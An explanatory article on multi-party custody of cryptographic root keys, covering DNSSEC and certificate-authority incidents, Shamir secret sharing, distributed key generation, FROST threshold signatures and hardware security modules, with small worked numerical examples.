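# Multi-party control of cryptographic root keys and certificate authorities

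## Why some keys are too powerful for one person

Multi-party control of cryptographic keys means storing and using a key so that no one person can misuse it or lose it for everyone else. Card payment networks, the companies that issue certificates to websites, and the operators of the internet's naming system all work this way, because each holds a few keys that a very large number of strangers depend on. Some of the methods are mathematical, but many are closer to the way a bank runs a vault. The same problem now arises with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy can run or alter the model.

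### Signatures, certificates and chains of trust

A key is a long number that a computer uses in a calculation. Keys for digital signatures come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a document, the owner's computer combines it with the private key to produce another number, the signature, which fits only that document. Anyone with the public key can check the fit. Forging a signature without the private key, or working out the private key from the public one, would take an impractical amount of computing.

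A valid signature proves that somebody applied the private key to that exact text, but it gives no evidence of who did it or whether they were authorized to. Most of the trouble with powerful keys comes from this limitation.

A public key also doesn't identify its owner. A browser that connects to a bank receives a public key from whatever machine answers, and it needs some reason to treat the key as the bank's. A certificate provides that reason. It is a short document, signed by a certificate authority (CA), stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular site. Before signing, the CA has to verify that whoever requested the certificate controls the site's domain, as the network company Cloudflare explains in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

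The browser checks the CA's signature with the CA's public key, so it also needs a reason to trust that key. Usually another certificate provides it. A CA keeps its most important private key, the root key, offline, and uses it to certify an intermediate key for daily work. The site's certificate therefore leads to the intermediate key, and the intermediate's certificate leads to the root. This chain of trust ends at a trust anchor, the public half of a root key, which the software accepts without further proof. *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone* describes trust in such an anchor as "assumed and not derived", meaning that somebody decided on it outside the system that relies on it. For the web, the decision is mostly made by the maker of the browser or operating system, who ships the software with a list of trusted CAs called a root store.

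### What one dishonest holder could do

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into numeric addresses. In its original form it has no protection against forgery, so anyone on the network path between the user and the server can change the answer unnoticed. DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers. Its chain of trust starts from one root key, the key signing key (KSK). *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) calls the public half of this key the "single trust anchor" of the whole system. The present KSK is the third to sign the root. It took over on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS.

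An affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names, operates the KSK. The KSK signs only the set of keys in use at the root, including the zone signing key (ZSK), which the American company Verisign uses to sign the root's data. A dishonest person with the KSK could make their own ZSK without Verisign's help, sign it with the KSK, and use it to sign false records for .com or .jp. They could then forge records further down the hierarchy, even those of a single bank. Any resolver (a server that looks up names on users' behalf) that checks DNSSEC signatures would accept the result. But the forger would also need a way to get the false answers to the resolver, such as a position on the network path. If a victim did reach the wrong address, their browser would still ask the site for a certificate.

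That second check depends on CA keys. Anyone who holds one can vouch for any website, including those whose owners have never dealt with the CA. According to Cloudflare, one rogue CA is therefore enough to put everyone at risk. Cloudflare had just learned that a Croatian CA named Fina had issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing.

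According to Cloudflare, an attacker exploiting this would have needed one of the certificates and its private key, victims whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept traffic between those victims and 1.1.1.1. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Cloudflare found no signs that anyone had rerouted traffic for 1.1.1.1 across the internet, though it had no reliable way to detect interference close to a victim.

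Payment keys are different because they have no public half. When a customer types a PIN, the terminal encrypts it with a secret key, and the equipment at the other end decrypts it with the same key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, says that an outsider who obtains a key of this kind can decrypt past and future messages and encrypt false ones. To profit from a payment key, a dishonest holder would also need recordings of encrypted PINs and the card details that go with each PIN. How far back the damage reached would depend on how often the network had changed the key.

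So a stolen or misused key is never quite enough for an attack by itself. But the other things an attacker needs are a poor safeguard, because the key's custodians control none of them.

Barker and Barker ordinarily advise designing systems so that the compromise of one key exposes as little as possible, for instance by giving each person or purpose a separate key. This advice doesn't work for a root key, because its purpose is to support many other keys. A root key is also hard to replace, since after a root CA's key is compromised, everyone who relied on it has to obtain and install a new trust anchor. Barker and Barker acknowledge in their draft that for such keys "elaborate precautions to avoid compromise may be justified."

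### Four separate harms

The word "compromised" covers several things that can happen to a key, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), the emergency plan for the DNS root, rightly lists theft, loss, disclosure and unauthorised use separately.

The harm most people think of first is that someone copies the key. The original stays where it was, so the custodian may not notice the theft, and the thief can use the copy anywhere, free of the physical and procedural controls on the original. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind. The only remedy is to revoke the key and replace it.

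An intruder, or an employee with the wrong permissions, can use a key without authorization and without copying it, by having the key's own equipment do the signing. In 2011, attackers broke into the systems of the Dutch CA DigiNotar and obtained hundreds of certificates this way. Cutting off the intruder's access stops further misuse, but the signatures already made stay valid until somebody revokes them.

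People authorized to use a key can also sign something false. This happened with Fina's certificates, which the CA attributed to a mistake its own staff made while entering addresses for a test. A second person helps only if they check the document against something other than what the first person says.

If a key is lost rather than copied, nobody can forge signatures with it, but nobody can make legitimate ones either. IANA's plan assumes that the operator would discover the loss of the KSK by the next ceremony that needed the key, with at least 33 days of ready-made signatures left. Operators of resolvers must get at least 30 days' notice to install a new trust anchor, and a resolver without it stops working. That is little time compared with the planned replacement that ended in October 2026, for which ICANN and Verisign published the new key 21 months before it took over. *The 2024-2026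 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) found that adoption took about 500 days to pass 95% among the resolvers that report which keys they hold.

Each spare copy of a key makes it less likely to be lost but easier to steal. Requiring another person to be present when the key is used makes misuse harder, but it also makes it more likely that the key will one day be unusable because someone is in hospital.

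### Dual control, split knowledge and quorum

Custodians have three devices for dealing with this, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Dual control is a rule that at least two people must act together to perform an action. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, says in its *dual control* entry that no single person may access or use the protected material.

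Split knowledge restricts what each person knows about a key, regardless of what they are able to do. In NIST's *split knowledge* entry, custodians divide a key into n shares, k of which are needed to rebuild it. Someone with only k − 1 shares learns nothing about the key except possibly its length.

A person who "learns nothing" from their part of a key must be no closer to guessing the whole. Suppose the key is the four-digit number 7305 (real ones run to dozens or hundreds of digits). If it is cut in half, the person holding "73" has only 100 possibilities to try instead of 10,000. The card industry's data security standard, which the Russian compliance site Securitm reproduces, therefore does not accept a key that someone has "simply split into two parts". A proper division gives one person a random number, say 2918, and the other 5497. Adding them digit by digit and dropping the tens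 gives 7305, but either number alone is compatible with all 10,000 keys.

A quorum is the smallest number of holders needed to act. The card industry's PIN rules, available on Securitm, use the term "m-of-n scheme" for an arrangement in which m of the n shares are enough.

Suppose the key 7305 now belongs to a small firm run by Ana, Ben and Chloe. In the first arrangement, they print it on a card and put the card in a safe with two locks. Ana has the key to one lock and Ben has the key to the other. This is dual control, because neither can open the safe alone. But the first time they open it, both read the number, and either can then sign alone without the safe, so there is no split knowledge. The arrangement is formally a two-of-two quorum, but not a useful one, because nobody can stand in for Ben if he falls ill.

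They try again, with Ana holding 2918 and Ben holding 5497. Each types their number into a signing device out of the other's sight, and the device adds the two and stores the sum as the key. Nobody has ever known the key. But the device signs for anyone sitting at it, so Ana can sign by herself on Fridays, when she is alone in the office. This is split knowledge without dual control, and it is easy to miss because they were careful when they created the key.

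A quorum can also exist without the other two, because the definition allows m to be one. If all three partners keep a copy of 7305 in a desk drawer, the firm has a one-of-three quorum. It will probably never lose its key, but it has no other protection.

The firm wants hardware that generated the key internally, has never displayed it, and signs only when any two of the three partners present their cards. This combines all three devices. The DNS root uses a larger version. Activating its key signing key (KSK) normally takes the credentials of three of seven crypto officers, who are outside volunteers, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*.

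When a key requires m of its n holders to act together, up to m − 1 dishonest holders cannot use it on their own, and up to n − m holders can be missing without preventing the rest from using it. A three-of-seven quorum can therefore withstand two conspirators or four absentees. Raising m gives more protection against misuse but less against loss, and improving both requires adding holders.

Split knowledge is meant to prevent copying of the key, dual control is meant to prevent unauthorized use, and the spare holders in a quorum guard against loss. None of these measures does much to prevent signing the wrong thing.

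### Acting alone and acting unseen

All of this is meant to prevent anyone from acting alone. The alternative is detection, which lets people act alone but tries to ensure that their actions are seen. The card industry has long accepted either approach. One control objective in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2014) is that organisations use keys in a manner that "prevents or detects their unauthorized usage".

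The main way to detect bad web certificates is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that CAs have issued. Cloudflare says the logs expose a bad certificate after it has been issued but do not directly prevent one. They are therefore useful against honest mistakes, the harm that quorums handle worst. If two employees mistakenly sign a certificate with the wrong address on it, they will satisfy any rule about dual control, but anyone who checks the log can see the wrong address.

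Somebody has to read the logs, though. Fina submitted its certificates for 1.1.1.1 to the public logs, the first dated February 2024, but the public reports that prompted Cloudflare's investigation didn't come until September 2025.

Detection also depends on the misuse leaving evidence that other people can find. A forged certificate does, because the attacker has to present it to the victim's browser, and many browsers now refuse a certificate without proof of logging. Misuse of the DNS root key is harder to detect. The operator uses the key in recorded ceremonies before witnesses, who may well notice misuse in the room but would not see someone using a copy elsewhere. Misuse of payment keys is the hardest to detect, because a thief with a copied key can decrypt recorded PINs on a private computer, leaving no log for others to check. By the time fraud shows up in customers' accounts, the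 thief already has the PINs. Detection therefore comes too late to be the main defence for such a key, and its custodians have to put most of their effort into preventing anyone from getting a copy.

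## Splitting a key, and signing without putting it back together

The small firm that split 7305 into 2918 and 5497 would lose its key if either partner lost a number. Payment networks accept a similar risk when they split a key into binary components and need every component to recover it. A three-of-seven quorum needs a different kind of split, in which any three holders can recover the key but two holders together learn nothing about it.

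Ordinary locks can do this, but they take an impractical number of locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. Every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. Eleven people form 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Even a three-of-seven cabinet would need 21 locks and 15 keys per person.

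### Points on a curve

In Adi Shamir's solution, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and m determine a polynomial whose highest power of x is m − 1. With one point too few, the curve could still cross the axis at any height.

Suppose the key is 13. The dealer, meaning whoever divides the key, picks two random numbers, 10 and 2, and writes down

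f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, so after each calculation the dealer divides by 17 and keeps only the remainder. For holder 1 the formula gives 13 + 10 + 2 = 25, which leaves 8. The seven shares are:

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share f(x) | 8 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 11 |

Holders 5 and 7 happen to have the same number, but this does no harm because a share consists of both the number and its position x.

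To recover the key, three holders multiply their shares by weights and add the results. The weight for a holder at position xᵢ is the product, over the other holders present, of xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ). For holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so the key is 3·8 − 3·7 + 1·10 = 13. The weights depend only on who is present. Holders 2, 5 and 7 would use 8, 9 and 1, and 8·7 + 9·11 + 1·11 = 166, which again leaves 13. (Fractions become whole numbers in this arithmetic: a half is 9, because twice 9 is 18, which leaves 1.)

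If holders 1 and 2 conspire, they can compute 3·8 − 3·7 = 3, which tells them that the key equals 3 plus holder 3's number. But that number could be anything from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different key. If the key were 0, the curve would be 4x + 4x². If it were 5, the curve would be 5 + 5x + 15x². Both curves pass through the conspirators' two points, and so does exactly one curve for each of the other possible keys. Since the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 17 keys remain equally likely. This holds however much computing power the conspirators have, whereas an attacker with enough computing power could forge a digital signature.

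Taking remainders helps hide the key. Without that step, holders 1 and 2 would have 25 and 41. If they knew that the dealer had used only whole numbers from 0 to 16, they could narrow the key down to 9, 11, 13 or 15.

The coefficients also have to be truly random. *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* (Schneier, 1992) warns that otherwise the scheme is only as good as the random number generator behind it. If holder 1 guessed that the dealer's generator had produced 10 and 2, they could subtract both from their own 8 to get −4, which is 13 modulo 17. This would give them the key without the help of two other holders. Even a small departure from randomness leaks information. If the dealer refused to use zero as the last coefficient, holders 1 and 2 could rule out 9 as the key.

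Real systems replace 17 with a very large prime, often one of about 76 digits, but the procedure is the same.

Blakley's *Safeguarding Cryptographic Keys*, published a few months before Shamir's paper in 1979, independently reached the same goal by a different method. In the three-holder version, the secret is a point in space and each share is a plane through that point. Any two planes narrow the secret to a line, and the third fixes the point. Shamir thought this scheme somewhat less efficient than his own, and the methods described below build on Shamir's.

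### Replacing the shares but keeping the key

During the life of a long-lived key, custodians leave and shares leak. Shamir points out that custodians can issue new shares without changing the key by drawing a new curve that crosses the axis at the same height. In the example, adding 5x + 3x² to the old curve would change the first three shares from 8, 7 and 10 to 16, 12 and 1, and 3·16 − 3·12 + 1·1 is still 13.

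A thief who stole shares 1 and 2 before the change and share 3 afterwards would calculate 3·8 − 3·7 + 1·1 = 4, which is useless. So the thief has to collect a whole quorum between one change and the next. But the old shares still work with each other, so the custodians have to destroy them. When someone leaves, their share must also be destroyed, and Shamir counts a share as deleted only when even its former holder can no longer get at it.

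Giving one person several points gives that person more weight in the quorum. Shamir imagines a company where any three executives can sign a cheque, vice-presidents hold two points each, and the president holds three. A vice-president then needs only one colleague to sign, and the president can sign alone. This may suit a company's cheques, but for a root key it would bring back the single powerful holder that the quorum was meant to remove.

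### The dealer and the machine

The company in Shamir's example has a signing device that reads three executives' magnetic cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir says the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secrets, but this is true only while it is idle. During signing it contains the whole key, so someone who had tampered with it beforehand could have it save a copy and then sign cheques without the cards.

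The dealer poses a similar problem when the key is created, because the dealer knows the key before anyone else has a share. The holders have to trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them after handing out the shares (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*). The holders have no way to confirm the deletion.

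A dealer can also hand out a wrong share, through malice or a software fault. With Shamir's scheme alone, the holders would probably find out only when they tried to use the key, perhaps years later. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check their shares at once. The version that Connolly and colleagues describe, which Paul Feldman published in 1987, relies on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. A small version of this calculation is to raise 8 to a power and keep the remainder after dividing by 103, though the numbers would have to be much larger to make it hard to reverse. The remainders repeat each time the power increases by 17, so they fit the arithmetic of the example.

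The dealer publishes 8 raised to the power of each number in the formula:

- 8¹³ leaves 30
- 8¹⁰ leaves 93
- 8² leaves 64

Holder 2, whose share is 7, calculates 8⁷ and gets 72. Holder 2 then raises the second published number to the power x and the third to the power x², where x = 2, and multiplies all three numbers together. The product, 30 × 93² × 64⁴, also leaves 72, so the share is on the curve. If the dealer had sent 6 instead of 7, holder 2 would have got 9 and known that something was wrong. The check works because multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents, and 13 + 10·2 + 2·4 = 41, which leaves 7.

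All seven holders have to confirm that they saw the same published numbers, or the dealer could show each of them a different curve. Publishing gives up some of Shamir's protection, because anyone able to work backwards from 30 would get the key, 13. But 30 is the public key for the private key 13, so that person could have forged the owner's signatures anyway.

### Generating a key that nobody has seen

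Feldman's check can expose a dishonest dealer, but a dealer who passes it may still keep a copy of the key. Distributed key generation removes this risk by making every holder a dealer. Each of the seven chooses a random curve, sends every other holder one point on it, and publishes the numbers needed to check those points. Each holder then adds the points they received to one from their own curve and keeps the total as their share.

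Adding the seven curves gives another curve of the same type, which crosses the axis at the sum of the seven starting numbers. If these were 4, 9, 1, 16, 2, 11 and 4, the sum would be 47, so the key would be 13 modulo 17. Nobody ever calculates this sum, because each person keeps their starting number secret.

It is hard to ensure that nobody can choose a contribution after seeing everyone else's. Gennaro, Jarecki and colleagues (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, found that a widely used protocol by Torben Pedersen did not ensure this, so an attacker controlling a few participants could influence which key came out. The group disqualifies participants who misbehave, so the attacker can compare the public keys that would result with and without one of their own participants, then get that participant disqualified if the key without them looks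 better. By choosing between two keys, an attacker who wants the last binary digit to be 0 can get it three times out of four instead of half the time.

This doesn't reveal the private key, but it breaks the randomness assumption behind many security proofs. Gennaro and colleagues designed a replacement that produces properly random keys but requires extra messages. They also proved that Pedersen's simpler protocol is good enough for some purposes, including the type of signature that FROST produces. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* presents a later protocol that always finishes, in three rounds, if most participants are honest, even when the attacker chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running.

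Practical systems can handle faults more simply. Fedimint is software that lets a group of "guardians" hold bitcoin jointly. According to Fedimint's *Distributed Key Generation*, if any guardian sends an invalid value during setup, the whole group starts again rather than disqualifying that guardian. One uncooperative guardian can therefore prevent the key from being created, although the finished key can tolerate some faulty guardians. That seems acceptable for a procedure that a small group of people who know each other performs once.

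### Signing with the pieces

A threshold signature scheme lets the holders sign without assembling the key. Each holder makes a partial signature with their own share, and the partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature. If the holders had to assemble the key to use it, generating it in pieces would only postpone the risk of having the whole key in one place.

FROST does this for Schnorr signatures, a common type whose arithmetic is simple enough to split. To sign alone, the owner of private key s picks a fresh random number r and calculates R = 8ʳ. The owner then puts R, the public key and the message through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable number. The result, c, is called the challenge. Finally, the owner calculates z = r + c·s. The signature is R and z. Anyone can verify it by checking that 8ᶻ equals R multiplied by the public key to the power c.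 The number r hides s, because an outsider who sees only z and c has one equation with two unknowns.

The private key enters this formula only through a multiplication and an addition, so several people can each multiply c by their own weighted share. The results add up to c·s without anyone knowing s.

In the example, holders 1, 2 and 3 want to sign a message. A coordinator, which has no share and can be any computer, passes information between them.

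In the first round, each signer picks two secret, single-use random numbers, called nonces. Holder 1 picks 2 and 3 and sends the coordinator the remainders of 8² and 8³, which are 64 and 100. These remainders are called commitments because they tie holder 1 to the nonces. With numbers of realistic size, they do this without revealing the nonces. The other two signers do the same.

In the second round, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer hashes the public key, the message, the list and their own position to get a binding factor. They multiply their second nonce by this factor and add the first. If holder 1's factor is 4, their combined nonce is 2 + 3·4 = 14. Everyone can calculate R from the commitments without knowing anyone else's nonces, and here R = 14. Hashing R with the public key and the message gives the challenge, say 6. Each signer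 then adds 6 times their weighted share to their combined nonce and returns the result.

| Holder | Nonces | Binding factor | Combined nonce | Weighted share | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 14 | 3·8 → 7 | 14 + 6·7 → 5 |
| 2 | 5 and 1 | 6 | 11 | −3·7 → 13 | 11 + 6·13 → 4 |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 2 | 14 | 1·10 → 10 | 14 + 6·10 → 6 |

Finally, the coordinator adds the partial signatures, 5 + 4 + 6 = 15, and publishes R = 14 and z = 15. To check the signature, a stranger calculates 8¹⁵ and 14 × 30⁶. Both leave 66, so the signature is valid. No person or machine ever had the private key, 13.

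Connolly and colleagues include versions of FROST whose signatures pass the normal checks for Ed25519 and Ed448, two standard signature types. An organisation could therefore move from one signer to a quorum without the people who check its signatures having to change their software. However, the signature doesn't show which key holders took part, so the holders have to keep their own records if they want to hold each other to account.

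The binding factor prevents a forgery attack that worked against earlier schemes of this kind, in which an attacker ran many signing sessions at once and mixed pieces from them. It ties each partial signature to one message and one list of commitments, so an attacker can't combine pieces from different sessions into a valid signature.

A signer must never use the same nonces twice. Each partial signature is an equation with three unknowns, namely the two nonces and the share, so three partial signatures with the same nonces are normally enough to solve for the share. Many single-signer systems calculate the nonce from the key and the message to avoid relying on a random number generator. In FROST, this could expose a signer's share, because a dishonest participant could request signatures on the same message repeatedly while changing their own commitments. The signer would then answer different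 challenges with the same nonces. FROST signers therefore need fresh randomness for every signature.

The scheme is safe from forgery even if the attacker controls the coordinator and all but one of the holders needed for a quorum. Disrupting it is much easier, because a session produces no valid signature if one chosen signer returns a wrong number or drops out. The coordinator can check each partial signature separately, find out who sent a bad one, and try again without that person. FROST leaves this to the operators, though a companion protocol called ROAST adds it.

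FROST also doesn't check whether a message should be signed. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check messages themselves so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". If seven automated servers approve whatever the coordinator sends them, an intruder who controls the coordinator can get anything signed without stealing a share.

### NIST's threshold project

Connolly and colleagues published FROST through the research arm of the internet's standards community, and their document states that it is not a standard. NIST has been working on threshold cryptography since 2018, and its project page, *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, lists four workshops between 2019 and 2026. The notes on threshold Schnorr signatures that NIST released in August 2022 are still a draft.

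The main step so far came in January 2026, when *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit threshold versions of NIST's existing signature and encryption methods, as well as newer methods that might be easier to split. Each team has to provide a specification, open-source code, performance measurements and a list of relevant patents. NIST aims to create a public collection of reference material for experts to examine, and may later develop recommendations from it.

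Teams first had to present their plans. By October 2026, NIST had received 60 written previews in three rounds of 26, 10 and 24. A FROST team took part, and three other teams proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. The original deadline for complete submissions was 19 October 2026, with a first report expected in about 2027. But the last preview talks were not held until 13 October, and in late November NIST had still not confirmed new deadlines.

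The ML-DSA proposals matter for root keys because root keys stay in use for many years. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break FROST, as it would ordinary Schnorr signatures. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035, except in combination with a quantum-resistant one. ML-DSA signing is harder to divide among key holders because the signer has to test each candidate signature and discard many, and the test involves secret values that the holders would have to check jointly without revealing them.

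### How many holders, and how many to act

The holders have to choose m and n whether they rebuild the key or sign with the pieces. For a rough calculation, suppose each holder is available on a given day with probability 90% and is corrupt with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three of seven are corrupt is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or 0.36%, where 35 is the number of ways to pick three people from seven. Adding the chances for four or more brings the total to 0.38%.

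The last column of the table gives the probability that the key becomes unrecoverable if each share has a 5% chance of permanent loss.

| Arrangement | Able to act on a given day | Enough corrupt holders to misuse the key | Key lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-7 | 99.98% | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
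| 4-of-7 | 99.7% | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 5-of-7 | 97.4% | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

Requiring everyone to act is a bad choice for any key that is hard to replace. A 3-of-3 group that can't meet today can meet next week, so the 72.9% figure mostly reflects an inconvenience. The 14.3% risk is far more serious, and the IACR, the cryptographers' professional association, ran into it in its 2025 election.

With seven holders, raising the quorum from three to five swaps the figures in the last two columns. A quorum of three, which the DNS root uses, suits a key whose loss would be worse than its misuse, or whose misuse other safeguards would probably stop. A quorum of five makes more sense for a key that the custodians could replace within a day but whose misuse would be catastrophic.

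Shamir recommends n = 2m − 1, which for seven holders means a quorum of four. The group can then withstand three conspirators or three absentees. On the table's assumptions, 4-of-7 is better than 2-of-3 in every column. Shamir also saw the choice as political, because m sets the size of both the majority that can act and the minority that can block it.

Nobody knows the true probability that a keyholder is corrupt, and the results depend heavily on it. If it were 10% instead of 5%, the chance of misuse would rise almost sevenfold under 3-of-7, to 2.6%, and about thirtyfold under 5-of-7, but only to 0.018%. The table's comparisons between arrangements are more reliable than any single figure in it.

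### When holders fail together

The calculation's assumption that the seven holders are independent is even weaker, because people who hold shares of the same key usually have a lot in common.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that gives an attacker all seven shares at once, such as a flaw in the software that all the custodians use. The risk of misuse then rises from 0.38% to about 1.4% under 3-of-7, and from 0.0006% to about 1% under 5-of-7. Raising the quorum from three to five now reduces the risk by only about a quarter, instead of by a factor of hundreds. Once a common cause dominates the risk, the custodians gain more from removing it than from adding holders.

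A shared employer is the most ordinary example. A manager who can dismiss three holders, or give them instructions they have no reason to question, may in effect control three shares. They are also likely to be away at the same time, during a strike or company holiday. Holders who live in one country face the same courts and security services, which may be able to compel them all to cooperate in secret. A closed border could also keep them all from reaching the place where they use the key.

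Flaws in software or hardware can defeat the quorum even when every holder is honest. If all seven holders use the same program and its random numbers are predictable, an attacker may be able to calculate their shares without approaching any of them. NIST's *Enter the Threshold* cites Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted secrets from a protected area of Intel processors, and calls for diversity as well as redundancy. Seven identical machines provide redundancy, but the same attack could work on all of them.

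Custodians can check for this by counting the holders who depend on each employer, country and supplier. If any one of these accounts for m or more holders, it could be enough to misuse the key. If any accounts for more than n − m, its withdrawal would leave too few people to act. Under 4-of-7, both rules set the limit at three holders. Under 3-of-7, the limit is two, so the seven holders would have to come from at least four countries and use at least four independently written programs. It is fairly easy to find people in four countries, but much harder to find four sound programs for the same signing scheme and enough experts to audit them all. A badly written fourth program could put more shares at risk than it protects.

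## What a hardware security module enforces and what it cannot know

Most custodians of root keys keep the whole key in a hardware security module (HSM), a small computer in a protective case, instead of signing with separate shares. They rely on the module's construction to stop anyone from copying the key or using it alone. Banks adopted the idea in the 1970s because they didn't trust ordinary operating systems to hide customers' PINs from the banks' own staff, according to Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of a security textbook. Confidential computing later brought similar isolation to ordinary server processors.

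### Keeping a key inside

The custodian tells the HSM to generate a key pair. The HSM does this using a random number generator inside its case, and only the public key comes out. To get a signature, a program sends the HSM the data and the label of the key to use, and the HSM returns the signature. Custodians can mark a private key so that it can leave the HSM only in encrypted form, or so that it can't leave at all.

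In the first hardware security modules, opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. Changing the batteries did the same, so custodians had to reload the keys afterward from parts that different departments kept in separate safes. Anderson found that managers often gave the engineer all the parts to save themselves trouble. One dishonest engineer got them to type the parts into a laptop that recorded their keystrokes.

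An attacker could also avoid the lid by cutting through the case. Manufacturers responded by setting the core in hard epoxy, but a patient attacker could scrape it away. The best products surround the core with a mesh of fine conducting lines, and the HSM erases its keys if any line breaks. In the IBM 4758, the leading model of the early 2000s, the lines ran through material so similar to them that an attacker would struggle to find them. Anderson and his students worked on the 4758 for five years without finding a way through its hardware.

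Keys can remain in an HSM's memory after it loses power. In one HSM that had held the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values when the power came back on. Below about −20°C, memory can also keep its contents for several seconds without power, so good HSMs have temperature alarms. But an aircraft hold can reach −40°C, so an HSM that erases itself in the cold may do so during delivery. Each extra alarm makes theft harder but accidental loss more likely, which is the same tradeoff as in choosing a quorum.

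### Backups and unlocking cards

A faulty sensor can erase a key, so the key needs a backup. The HSM makes one by wrapping the key, or encrypting it under a second key, before it leaves the case. At the DNS root, the older HSMs wrote the wrapped key signing key (KSK) to smartcards, while the newer ones copy it to backup HSMs. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows the operator to export the private key only for backup or distribution between its two sites. The operator splits the wrapping key among seven outside holders, any five of whom can restore it.

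To use the KSK, staff insert the smartcards of three crypto officers into the HSM, one at a time. Each card has a PIN, but the published policy sets them all to 11223344, so the PINs add no security. Security depends on who can get to the cards, which stay in deposit boxes at the site while the officers keep the keys to the boxes.

### What an unlocked device will sign

The three officers unlock a session and must stay while the HSM is active, but they don't approve each signature with their cards. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the outside keyholders, ICANN's staff do the signing while the keyholders watch.

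The alternative is to require a quorum for each operation, so the holders approve one particular document and the HSM signs nothing else. FROST works this way because every signer has to do a calculation on the message. At the small firm run by Ana, Ben and Chloe, two of them could unlock the signing device at nine in the morning and leave it on, but then anyone who could reach it before closing time could get any number of documents signed. If the device instead required two cards for every document, an intruder who wanted 100 signatures would have to get 100 approvals.

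An operation quorum suits a key that signs a few times a year, but a CA that issues certificates day and night can't summon two people for each one. Its issuing keys therefore stay unlocked, and the intruders at DigiNotar could get certificates signed without removing a key from an HSM.

Even an operation quorum depends on what the approvers see. If they read the document on an ordinary computer, malware could show them one document and send the HSM another. A screen on the HSM itself at least shows them something the computer doesn't control. ICANN gave the built-in screen as one of its two main reasons for choosing the DNS root's new HSM, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, over its closest competitor.

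An HSM can only enforce rules about things it can detect, such as which cards people have inserted, which key and command a program has selected, and how often someone has used them. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) describes machines that sell codes for prepaid electricity meters. An HSM in each machine counts the electricity sold and stops sales at a credit limit, so a thief who takes the machine can't exceed it. At a bank, an HSM might let programs check PINs but not create them for new accounts.

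But the HSM in the vending machine can't check whether a customer has paid, and a CA's HSM can't check whether an applicant controls a domain. The people in the room have to enforce the rule that the KSK signs only the root's own set of keys. The HSM processes the data as a string of digits, and its signing calculation works just as well on a forged set of keys as on the real one.

### What the FIPS 140 levels test

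Buyers mostly compare HSMs by their rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard that licensed laboratories test against. The second version, FIPS 140-2, dates from 2001. Its successor, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and adopts an international standard. Both have four levels and cover matters such as key management, self-tests and the way operators identify themselves. The current levels differ most visibly in these respects:

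| Level | Physical protection | Operators identify themselves by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial construction | No requirement |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Role |
| 3 | Hard coating or case, with key erasure if someone opens a cover or door | Individual identity |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that trigger key erasure, and protection against induced faults | Individual identity, with more than one factor |

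Levels 3 and 4 are more than one step apart. IBM engineers originally proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three and the last. Anderson says that experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack, and that many of the better commercial products fell somewhere between Levels 3 and 4.

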